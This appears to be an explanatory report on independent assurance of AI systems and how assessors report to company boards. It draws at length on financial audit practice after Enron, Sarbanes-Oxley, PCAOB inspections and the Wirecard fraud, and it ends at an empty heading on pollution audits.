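# Independent technical assurance of AI systems and reporting to the board

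## What independent assurance is and why the reporting line matters

Independent technical assurance of an AI system is an examination of the system and the company's safeguards around it by people who did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. These assessors test the system, compare their findings with stated criteria and report a conclusion to the company's board of directors, which oversees the executives and can replace them. Most of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing and internal audit, two professions with long experience of giving directors information that managers would prefer to withhold.

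AI companies already test their own models. Their engineers measure whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, attack it with hostile prompts (red-teaming), and check the filters that should block dangerous answers. This work is internal engineering assurance when the teams doing it report to the executives responsible for building and releasing the system. It can be excellent, but it leaves directors with a problem, because everyone who handled the results before they reached the board works for an executive with a product to release.

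### Three parties and a conclusion

Assurance of an AI system is an independent assessor's stated conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a claim or a control meets set criteria. A control is any procedure or technical safeguard that should prevent, detect or correct a particular failure. This follows the accounting meaning of the term. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national issue of the international standard for assurance on matters outside the historical accounts, describes work in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion, and so raises the confidence of users "other than the responsible party".

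That definition requires at least three parties. Suppose a head of research, the responsible party, claims that a model's safeguards stop it from giving useful help with biological weapons. An assessor tests the claim, and the directors, who must decide whether to allow the release, are the users. Under the standard, the assessor cannot be the responsible party, a user, or the party that commissions the work. The responsible party may read the report but cannot be its only reader. If nobody else will see it, the responsible party and the assessor may still use the standard's methods, provided the report states a restriction on its use. So even a rigorous test does not provide assurance in this sense if its results go only to the team that built the system.

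All three roles can exist around a single company. The standard's example is a supervisory board that wants assurance about information from the executive board. *Three-party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds the case of a report on one sensitive disclosure, commissioned by the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts and, in listed American companies, have legal powers over the auditor). ICAEW regards such engagements as less usual and warns that the client may hope to pass the whole risk of a misstatement to the assessor.

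Who does the measuring also matters. In an attestation engagement, the company measures and the assessor checks the result, as when an AI developer runs its own tests and an outsider reviews the scores. In a direct engagement, the assessor designs and runs the measurement. A company that does its own measuring also chooses what to measure, so an assessor can confirm every score without noticing that an important test is missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, would therefore let auditors define metrics and criteria themselves.

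Assurance has two standard levels. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on whether the safeguard meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A director who hears that an assessor "found no problems" should ask which level of assurance the assessor provided, since a few days of light testing can also find no problems.

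AI researchers use these terms slightly differently from accountants. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes an assurance framework, reserves "audit" for examinations of a system's outcomes and "assurance" for examinations that also cover the processes behind them. Accountants treat an external audit as one kind of assurance, in which an outside body examines something against set criteria and gives a formal opinion that others can rely on.

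### Independence, real and visible

ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026) divides independence into independence of mind and independence in appearance. An assessor has independence of mind, which older texts call independence in fact, when they reach a conclusion free from influences that compromise judgement. They have independence in appearance when there are no circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that their objectivity had suffered. Rules concentrate on appearance because a director cannot observe an assessor's state of mind, but can find out who pays the assessor, what shares they hold and where they worked last year.

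The code lists five threats to independence, and a safety engineer at an AI company can easily face all of them at once. The engineer owns shares that gain value when the model ships (self-interest) and tests a filter they helped to design (self-review). They have defended the safeguards to customers and now have a position to protect (advocacy). The research lead is a friend of five years (familiarity), and an executive who would dislike an unfavourable finding decides on promotions (intimidation). The engineer's judgement may still be sound, but an informed outsider would hesitate to rely on it. Under the code, accountants should assess their own independence as that outsider would.

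Outside assessors face a similar difficulty because the company they assess usually chooses and pays them. The resulting pressure is called the client-pays problem. Self-review is also a risk. ICAEW warns that an assessor who first carries out a "readiness review" and advises on what to fix may later have to judge the results of that advice. The remedies in *Frontier AI Auditing* include compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

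The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced on the site *AI Act Documents*, defines "independent external" more strictly. Such a person or body does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and reaches conclusions free from the developer's control. A small testing firm that earned half its income from one AI company would struggle to meet that definition, even if its staff were honest.

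### The Three Lines Model

Companies usually describe these roles using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for internal auditors. The current series of versions began in 2013 with "lines of defense" in the title. In the 2020 revision, the first line is the people who deliver the product and run the controls. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, made up of company employees who check the controls. They are accountable primarily to the board, although they also report findings to management.

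The monitoring specialists are the group most often mistaken for independent assessors. They may have a separate budget, a senior title and a direct line to the board, but the IIA describes them as "never fully independent from management" because their support and challenge form part of management's decisions. Internal auditors keep their independence by staying out of those decisions and by not giving assurance on anything they run or recently ran.

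The institute revised the model again in July 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), the new text addresses boards first and calls for safeguards whenever the head of internal audit also takes on monitoring duties. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure stays the same. Marks complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that the description of the monitoring role is now so broad that almost any function fits it. An information security team, for instance, both runs its own controls and challenges those of others.

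The same ambiguity arises in classifying the staff of an AI company. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), the first detailed attempt, puts research leads and product managers among those who own the risk, and the risk, legal and compliance teams among those who monitor it. An evaluation team that tests each model before release fits best with the owners, since its results are used directly to decide whether to fix or release the model. A safety or policy team monitors risk when it challenges research leads over the company's safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached). Schuett was wary of giving such teams the formal monitoring role because they rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management.

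Red teams can be part of product development, independent assurance, or neither. When a research lead asks a red team to find weaknesses before launch, the team is helping to build the product. It might use the same prompts and skills if internal audit hired it to check whether other teams had missed something, but it would then be gathering evidence for the board.

The EU code commits developers of the most capable models to this division of roles. A board committee or a similar independent body oversees the risk process. Executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing the risk, and another executive, with no responsibility for research or product, supports and monitors their work. A head of internal audit or equivalent assures the board that the process is adequate, with outside help "as appropriate".

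How well any of this works is uncertain. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none, although 75% of internal auditors in a 2015 survey across 166 countries said their organisation followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better but still thin. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this finding concerns perceived risk, not actual risk. Schuett also cites critics who say that monitors often lack the skill to challenge the people they monitor, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. The model is useful for asking who answers to whom, but adopting it is weak evidence that a company is safe.

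### Engineers, internal auditors and outside assessors

| | Internal engineering assurance | Internal audit | External assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults and fix them | Tell the board whether controls work | Give directors or outsiders a conclusion they can rely on |
| Access | Daily contact with code, models and colleagues | Unrestricted in principle; security rules may narrow it | Whatever the contract allows |
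| Skill | Deepest knowledge of this system | Strong on controls and evidence; often short of AI specialists | Varies; may bring experience of several companies |
| Speed | Hours or days | Usually a planned cycle, with urgent reviews between | Often a snapshot at one date |
| Incentives | Pay and promotion come from executives who want to release | Company salary, but the board hires and dismisses the head | Wants the next contract and needs a reputation |
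| Recipient | Research and product managers | The board, usually through its audit committee, and management | Executives, directors, regulators or the public |

Engineers have two large advantages when they test their own system. They know which training run changed its behaviour, which test gives false alarms, and which filter a colleague switched off last week to fix something else. They can also correct a fault on the afternoon they find it. An outsider who arrives a month before launch has neither advantage, and a company that replaced its engineers' testing with outside audits would almost certainly become less safe.

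Speed matters more in AI than in most industries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) ranks assurance conclusions by how quickly they go out of date. Those about a model's behaviour do so fastest, because attackers find new ways round the safeguards and the models themselves change. Conclusions about access controls and monitoring last longer, and those about governance (who may stop a release, who hears about an incident) last longest. The paper puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly examination of model behaviour would fall about three releases behind, while a yearly review of who can halt a launch might still be current.

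Engineers cannot credibly vouch for their own work to someone who has reason to doubt it. They also cannot credibly tell the board that a release decision was consistent with the test results if the executive who made the decision sets their pay. Some of this suspicion extends to anyone the company employs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outside stakeholders and the public do not see internal audits as credible and independent, even though companies find them useful.

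That judgement is a little too broad, because "internal audit" can mean two things. Schuett distinguishes the organisational unit, which works independently of management and reports to the board, from any audit carried out inside the company. A head of internal audit whom the board appoints is in a much stronger position than a red team under the research director, though both work for the company.

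External auditors are more visibly independent than internal ones, but Schuett observes that they may lack context, that companies may keep sensitive research from them and that they usually see the company at a single moment. Schuett therefore treats external audit as a complement to internal audit. External assurance has also been narrow. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested particular capabilities, such as deception or cyberattack. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

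### The parts of a reporting line

An assessor's reporting line covers who appoints, pays, reviews and can remove the assessor, and who receives the findings first. Companies often say only that an assessor "reports to the board", which can leave much of this unclear. For the head of internal audit, the IIA specifies that the board should ensure the function's independence, including in the hiring and firing of its head; approve and resource the audit plan; receive the reports; and meet with the head without management present. The head may still report to a senior manager for administrative purposes.

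Different people may control an assessor's appointment, dismissal and pay. Directors may appoint an assessor whom the chief executive is free to dismiss, and the power to dismiss will influence the assessor more than the appointment. The assessor's pay always comes from the company, so financial independence depends on who sets the fee or bonus and who can cut the budget halfway through the year.

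Scope is easier to overlook. If executives decide which systems the assessor may examine and which questions to ask, the assessor can report honestly and promptly to the board and still miss what the directors needed to know. Limits on access also narrow the scope, so an assessor who may study safeguards but not incident records can examine less than the contract suggests.

The order in which people read the findings also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving full, unredacted reports to boards and executives, and summaries or redacted versions to the public. It is sensible to let engineers check a draft for factual errors, but letting an executive hold the draft until after the launch, or rewrite its conclusions, defeats the purpose of independent assurance. In a private meeting, directors can ask the assessor what changed between the first draft and the last, and the assessor can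 answer without the chief executive in the room.

Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a developer does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities well-founded information about serious risks. This keeps a route to the regulator open for ordinary staff, but it does not create one to the board. An engineer might reasonably want to raise a concern with the board without having to go to the regulator.

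### One finding and three managers

An invented example shows what the ordinary chain of command can do to bad news. Ten days before a launch, a tester at an AI company discovers that a safeguard against cyberattacks fails when the user rewords the request. A proper fix would take six weeks. The tester tells a team lead, who tells the head of safety, who tells the chief technology officer, who briefs the board. Suppose that each of these three managers, on receiving the finding intact, forwards it unsoftened with probability 0.8. The chance that the board sees it as the tester wrote it is

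0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

In this example, the finding can be weakened without anyone lying. The team lead adds the word "preliminary", the head of safety mentions that a partial patch is under way, and the chief technology officer includes the finding in a sentence about remaining risks. Each change is defensible, but the directors never learn that they had a reason to delay. With five managers instead of three, the chance that the finding reaches the directors intact falls to about 33%. To raise that chance to 90% with three managers, each would have to pass on the finding intact about 97% of the time.

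The chain also makes the absence of a warning less reassuring. Suppose 20 in every 100 launches produce a finding this serious, and about 10 of those findings reach the board intact. The directors hear no clear warning before the other 90 launches, but about 10 of those have a serious problem. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the directors' estimate of the risk only from 20% to about 11%.

The 0.8 is made up, and real managers will not all behave alike. A manager close to the release decision may soften results more than one far from it. Filtering by managers is also useful, because some alarming results come from broken tests, and a board that received every raw result would soon stop reading them. This is one reason the IIA says independence does not mean isolation. An assessor who reports directly to the board should still let the engineers check the facts and attach a reply, but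 the engineers have no power to stop the report.

A direct reporting line removes the three multiplications, but others remain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the directors understand a finding of this kind with probability 0.6 and, if they understand it, act on it with probability 0.7. They then act on 42% of the findings that reach them directly. If only intact findings can prompt action, they act on about 22% of those that pass through the three managers. The direct line nearly doubles the board's chance of acting, but the board still does not act on more than half of the serious findings.

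Understanding may be the harder of the two remaining steps. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, which is why Schuett argues that they need an independent ally inside the company. A director who cannot judge a technical finding will naturally ask the chief technology officer to explain it, and will then get the softened version after all. It helps to have directors with technical training, an adviser whom the board itself appoints, or an assessor who can explain what the result means for the decision at hand.

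A clear report can also go out of date. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes companies that deploy AI and find their approvals in order even though the system or its use has changed. For example, a supplier has updated the model, or staff have started using a document summarisation tool to rank documents. Erpenbach argues that boards should treat such changes as possible grounds for reopening approval, and ask at each review what the system now does and who relies on it.

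Finally, directors may understand a finding and release the product anyway, perhaps because they share the executives' wish to launch on time. Schuett lists what they could do instead, including replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety, but a reporting line does not oblige them to do any of it.

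## Financial audit after Enron

American law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to publish yearly accounts and have an outside accounting firm audit them. The auditor gathers evidence about the accounts and gives an opinion that investors can rely on without meeting the managers. Before 2002, managers at many companies in practice chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and bought consulting from the same firm. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress gave the main decisions about the auditor to independent directors. It also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect audit firms and write their standards.

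### From management's claims to an opinion

Managers make claims, called assertions, when they publish accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, sorts them into five types, and a single line in the accounts can contain all five. Suppose a manufacturer reports $40 million of pumps in its warehouses. Its managers are asserting that the pumps exist, that the figure includes all of them, that they are worth $40 million, that the company owns them, and that they are properly classified and described in the accounts.

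Each assertion needs its own test. An auditor who counts the pumps learns that they exist, but not whether anyone will buy them. Omissions are particularly hard to find, because a sample of recorded items cannot include one that nobody recorded. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, the auditor looks for omissions by sampling from a different source. For example, to find bills that the company left out of its debts, the auditor can sample the payments it made after the year ended.

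The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Many auditors start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, or $5 million for a pump maker earning $100 million before tax. They then set a lower limit for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because several small errors can add up to a material one.

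Before testing anything in detail, the auditor works out where errors are most likely by studying the company, its industry and its controls, and by reviewing what the audit firm learned when it accepted the client. If the pump maker pays its sales staff a bonus on quarterly revenue, the auditor will closely examine sales recorded in the last days of each quarter.

Tests of controls come next. Suppose a manager must approve every payment, and the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%. In the PCAOB's example the auditor checks 60 items and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 good items would be

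0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%,

so the auditor can reasonably conclude that the true rate is lower. A single failure weakens that conclusion a good deal, because a 5% failure rate produces no more than one failure in about 19% of such samples. For two failures the figure is about 42%, and at that point the auditor may well decide that the control is too unreliable to lean on.

Besides testing controls, the auditor runs substantive tests, which check the amounts themselves. In another PCAOB example, an auditor takes 50 items from an account of 1,000 and finds that the company has overstated those 50 by $3,000 in total. The sample is a twentieth of the account, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account. The account would fail if the tolerable misstatement were $50,000.

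Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Auditors may question employees, but the answers alone cannot support a conclusion that a control works.

The audit ends in one of four opinions. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* allows an unqualified or "clean" opinion when the auditor has followed the standards and concludes that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular problem. Under *AS 3105*, an adverse opinion states that the accounts do not present the company's position fairly, and a disclaimer states that the auditor gives no opinion, typically because the company could not or would not supply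 enough evidence. Investors know these categories, so managers cannot easily explain away an auditor's refusal to give a clean opinion. However, nearly all large companies receive a clean opinion, which does not distinguish a company that passed comfortably from one that barely passed.

### The audit risk model

No auditor checks every transaction, so some chance of error always remains. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. Auditors often break it into parts:

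audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it.

Suppose the auditor wants audit risk of no more than 5%. The account is a difficult one, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 1, the maximum, and estimates that the controls would catch about half of any material errors, which makes control risk 0.5. Then

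0.05 = 1 × 0.5 × detection risk, so detection risk = 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10.

The auditor's tests may miss at most 10% of the errors that get past the company. If the controls were worthless, the limit would be 5% and the auditor would need larger samples. The auditor can split this detection risk between different kinds of test. For example, an auditor might compare recorded sales with tonnes shipped and judge that this comparison would miss 30% of the errors that got past the company. The detailed tests could then miss up to a third of the errors the comparison missed, because 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.10.

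The auditor controls only the last term. The first two are facts about the company, which the auditor can misjudge. If the controls in the example catch nothing, actual audit risk is 1 × 1 × 0.10, or 10%, twice the target, and the auditor would not see this from the sample sizes.

Fraud causes a worse problem because multiplying the risks treats them as independent. A finance director who overrides the controls may also forge the documents that the auditor samples, in which case control risk and detection risk rise together. The PCAOB warns that the model is not a formula containing every relevant factor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets and oversees the PCAOB, cautions auditors in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* against concentrating on honest error and overlooking how managers could commit and conceal fraud.

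### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, used partnerships run by its own chief financial officer to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s, so the same firm performed two checks that should have been separate.

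In February 2001 senior Andersen partners, who knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive, met to discuss whether to keep the company as a client. One partner recorded in a note of the meeting that fees could reach $100 million a year, and the firm kept Enron. Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of the accounting. Enron's managers complained about Bass, and in March Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

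The consulting fees were only part of the pressure on Andersen. The audit fee was almost as large, and a partner whose career depended on one client would have felt pressure even without any consulting work. A later field experiment in India measured that pressure directly. In July 2002 a Senate subcommittee reported that Andersen had briefed Enron's audit committee on high-risk accounting from 1999 onwards, and that no director had objected or asked for a second opinion.

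WorldCom, a telephone company and another Andersen client, was a contrasting case in June 2002. Its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that managers had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. She took the matter to the chair of the audit committee instead, and the company disclosed a $3.8 billion misstatement within weeks.

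Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen's clients had left long before, and the firm did not survive. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which became law on 30 July, five weeks after the WorldCom disclosure.

### How Sarbanes-Oxley moved the auditor

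Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changes who the auditor works for by making the audit committee "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management. The auditor reports to the committee, whose members must be independent directors who take no consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Exchanges must refuse to list a company that does not comply (Fulcrum, *Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley*), and few boards would risk that.

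The same section requires the committee to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees with concerns about accounting. The EU's AI code of practice does not include such a route from ordinary staff to the board.

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the extent to which auditors review their own work. An audit firm may not keep an audit client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or perform management functions, among other services. Andersen's internal audit work for Enron would now be illegal. Tax advice and some other services remain lawful, but under section 202 the audit committee must approve them in advance and the company must disclose those approvals to investors.

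Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it to step aside after five years. The rule is meant to keep partners from becoming too familiar with the finance directors they meet every quarter. The firm itself can stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member countries may allow extensions.

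Enron's directors had heard that its accounting was risky, but a general warning is easy to accept without asking questions. Section 204 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore requires the auditor to tell the audit committee about the company's critical accounting policies, any alternative treatments discussed with management, and which treatment the auditor preferred. The committee must also receive important letters between the auditor and management, including the list of errors that management declined to correct. Directors can then ask why the company chose a treatment other than the one the auditor preferred.

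Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act extends the audit from a company's accounts to its controls over financial reporting. Management assesses these controls each year, and the auditor gives a separate opinion on them. This is expensive, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion. The Act also requires chief executives and finance directors to certify the accounts personally and forbids them to mislead or coerce the auditor.

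The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit committees formal power over the hiring and dismissal of auditors, but practice changed less. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 auditors at large firms for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors described audit committees as much more active and competent than before the Act, yet many still saw management as the driving force in these decisions. This is unsurprising because the finance director works with the auditors all year, while the committee meets a few times and will naturally ask the finance director's opinion of them.

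### Inspecting the auditors

Congress also created the PCAOB to check auditors' work. It registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms and individuals. It inspects the firms with the most listed clients (currently six) every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms cannot withhold funding in response to a harsh inspection.

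The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) shows how an inspection works. The inspectors reviewed 64 KPMG audits. They picked 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying emerging topics picked the other four. They examined only selected areas of each audit. In eight audits, they found that KPMG had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB lists these audits under the heading "Part I.A", and the share of inspected audits listed there is the usual measure of a firm's performance.

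An unsupported audit opinion can still be correct, and inspectors did not find that the opinion was wrong in any of KPMG's eight cases. They often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures but not the client's books. Inspectors also chose most of the audits for their risk, so the share of deficient audits is not an estimate for all KPMG audits. All eight deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk, a rate of 17%. None of the 12 chosen at random was deficient, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as about 22%.

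The PCAOB may publish its inspectors' criticisms of an audit firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to cooperate, but it also means that an audit committee choosing between two firms may not know which has the weaker quality control.

Inspectors still find breaches of the Act's independence rules. Failures involving the audit committee's advance approval of services, which section 202 has required since 2002, were among the most common breaches at KPMG in 2025.

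### Did audits improve?

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are the most obvious measure of whether the reforms worked. American companies made roughly 1,800 in 2006 and about 500 in 2019. The peak came after the reforms, but this does not necessarily mean they failed, because section 404 had just led companies and auditors to search for weak controls, and they found old errors. The later fall is encouraging, but companies can only correct mistakes that someone finds, so it could also mean that people were searching less.

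Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that financial reporting quality appeared to have improved, but that the research did little to establish the Act as the cause. The Act's effect is hard to isolate because new accounting rules came in at the same time, investors had become suspicious, and every surviving audit firm had seen Andersen collapse.

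Inspection has better evidence behind it, because some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, which allowed a comparison between auditors who could be inspected and those who could not. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) makes this comparison for auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported serious control weaknesses more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of managers manipulating profits. Countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the comparison supports the view that auditors work harder when they may be inspected.

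The latest inspection results look much better than those of a few years ago. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the following rates for the reports published in August 2026:

| Share of inspected audits with unsupported opinions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
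| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, also sees the figures as real progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). Results are worse outside the largest firms. In 2025 inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

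*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a sceptical analysis on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the combined fall from 20% to 8%. Continuing the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. The analysis raises the possibility that the inspectors' superiors softened the findings. Firms see a draft report and have 30 days to contest it with the board, and they can then ask the SEC to review the final version. All four firms' reports carried the same date in 2025, but the 2026 dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, which would fit a dispute over some of the reports.

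None of this is proof, as the analysis concedes, and the law keeps the relevant correspondence secret. At KPMG, inspectors made 48 risk-based, 12 random and four special selections in both 2024 and 2025, so the mix of audits offers no innocent explanation there. But inspectors could have chosen easier audits within those groups, or the firms could have improved. Directors are better placed than the public to find out, because audit firms may show inspection findings to their clients' audit committees. A committee can ask its auditor which findings were in the draft report but not the final one.

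### The regulator in 2026

Suspicion of the PCAOB has grown because it reports to the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. According to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor.

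The PCAOB keeps its legal powers to inspect and punish, but has less money to use them. CFO Dive reports that the SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. The PCAOB has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its strategy to 2030 would overhaul inspections to find poor audits faster and direct enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. Financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

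A new standard for audit firms' own quality control takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the SEC gave final approval on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The 2024 version would have required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems, but the PCAOB's new board proposed dropping that requirement (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November, the PCAOB also created five units within its enforcement division, including one called "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

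### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. EY had given the company's accounts clean opinions for roughly a decade. Because Wirecard was listed in Frankfurt, the case is little evidence about Sarbanes-Oxley or the PCAOB, but it is a severe test of whether a highly trained, formally independent auditor will notice missing cash.

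The cash was supposedly in accounts that trustees held for Wirecard in Asia. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had failed to confirm a large part of it directly with the bank in Singapore, and had instead relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard. This went against both of the PCAOB's main tests of reliability, which favor independent sources and evidence the auditor obtains directly. A larger sample of the same documents would not have helped. An auditor can examine every item and still miss the problem because the procedure was wrong or the evidence was false, which the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk.

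*Financial Times* journalists published detailed allegations about Wirecard from 2015 onwards. In 2019 the German financial regulator responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Wirecard's supervisory board, the non-executives who oversee management in a German company, had no audit committee until 2019.

A second assessor finally exposed the fraud. In October 2019 the supervisory board hired KPMG for a special investigation, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the disputed cash or much of the profit. EY then sought fresh confirmation for the 2019 accounts. Two banks in the Philippines replied that the documents were false, and EY refused to sign. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public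 interest.

### What a financial audit depends on

An auditor can call a company's accounts wrong only because both work from a written standard for correct accounts. Generally accepted accounting principles run to thousands of pages and cover questions such as when a sale counts as revenue and how to value unsold stock. They leave room for judgement, which Enron exploited, but a finance director who disputes a finding has to argue from the same text as the auditor. No comparably detailed and settled text defines an adequate safeguard on an AI model.

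Auditors also depend on the records a company keeps every year. The company enters each transaction in its books, and most transactions also leave a record with a customer, supplier or bank that has no reason to lie. Auditors rely heavily on these outside records, and at Wirecard, forged bank documents made the company's books appear to be confirmed by outside sources. Auditors can also compare this year's records with last year's, and one company's with its competitors'. Because they return every year, they learn which errors a company tends to make.

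Audit firms can lose money when they are wrong. American investors can sue an auditor over false accounts in the documents for a new share issue, and the auditor must then show that it investigated with reasonable care. The threat can be small elsewhere, as in Germany, where the law capped an auditor's liability for negligence at a listed company at €4 million when Wirecard collapsed. Parliament raised the cap to €16 million in 2021 and removed it for gross negligence. Liability may also lead auditors to choose procedures that they can defend in court over ones more likely to find fraud.

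Individual accountants need a licence, which they can lose, and a firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a listed company. These requirements give partners a reason to protect their right to practise as well as their fees. They also limit the supply of auditors. Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, so a regulator that put one of them out of business would leave large companies with very few alternatives.

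The last requirement is an inspector whom the audit firms do not choose. Before 2002, the large firms reviewed one another's work. Arthur Andersen passed its last such review, which Deloitte carried out, and announced the result in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt.

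## Audits where the audited firm chooses the auditor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor at listed companies from managers to independent directors. In most other markets for audits, managers choose the auditor, agree the fee and can hire someone else the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

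It is hard to tell how much this client-pays problem distorts audits, because a lenient report on a bad company can look the same as an honest report on a good one. Credit ratings allow an indirect test. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, but nobody knows what the correct ratings were. Pollution is easier to study because a second person can measure the same chimney again.

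### Pollution audits in Gujarat

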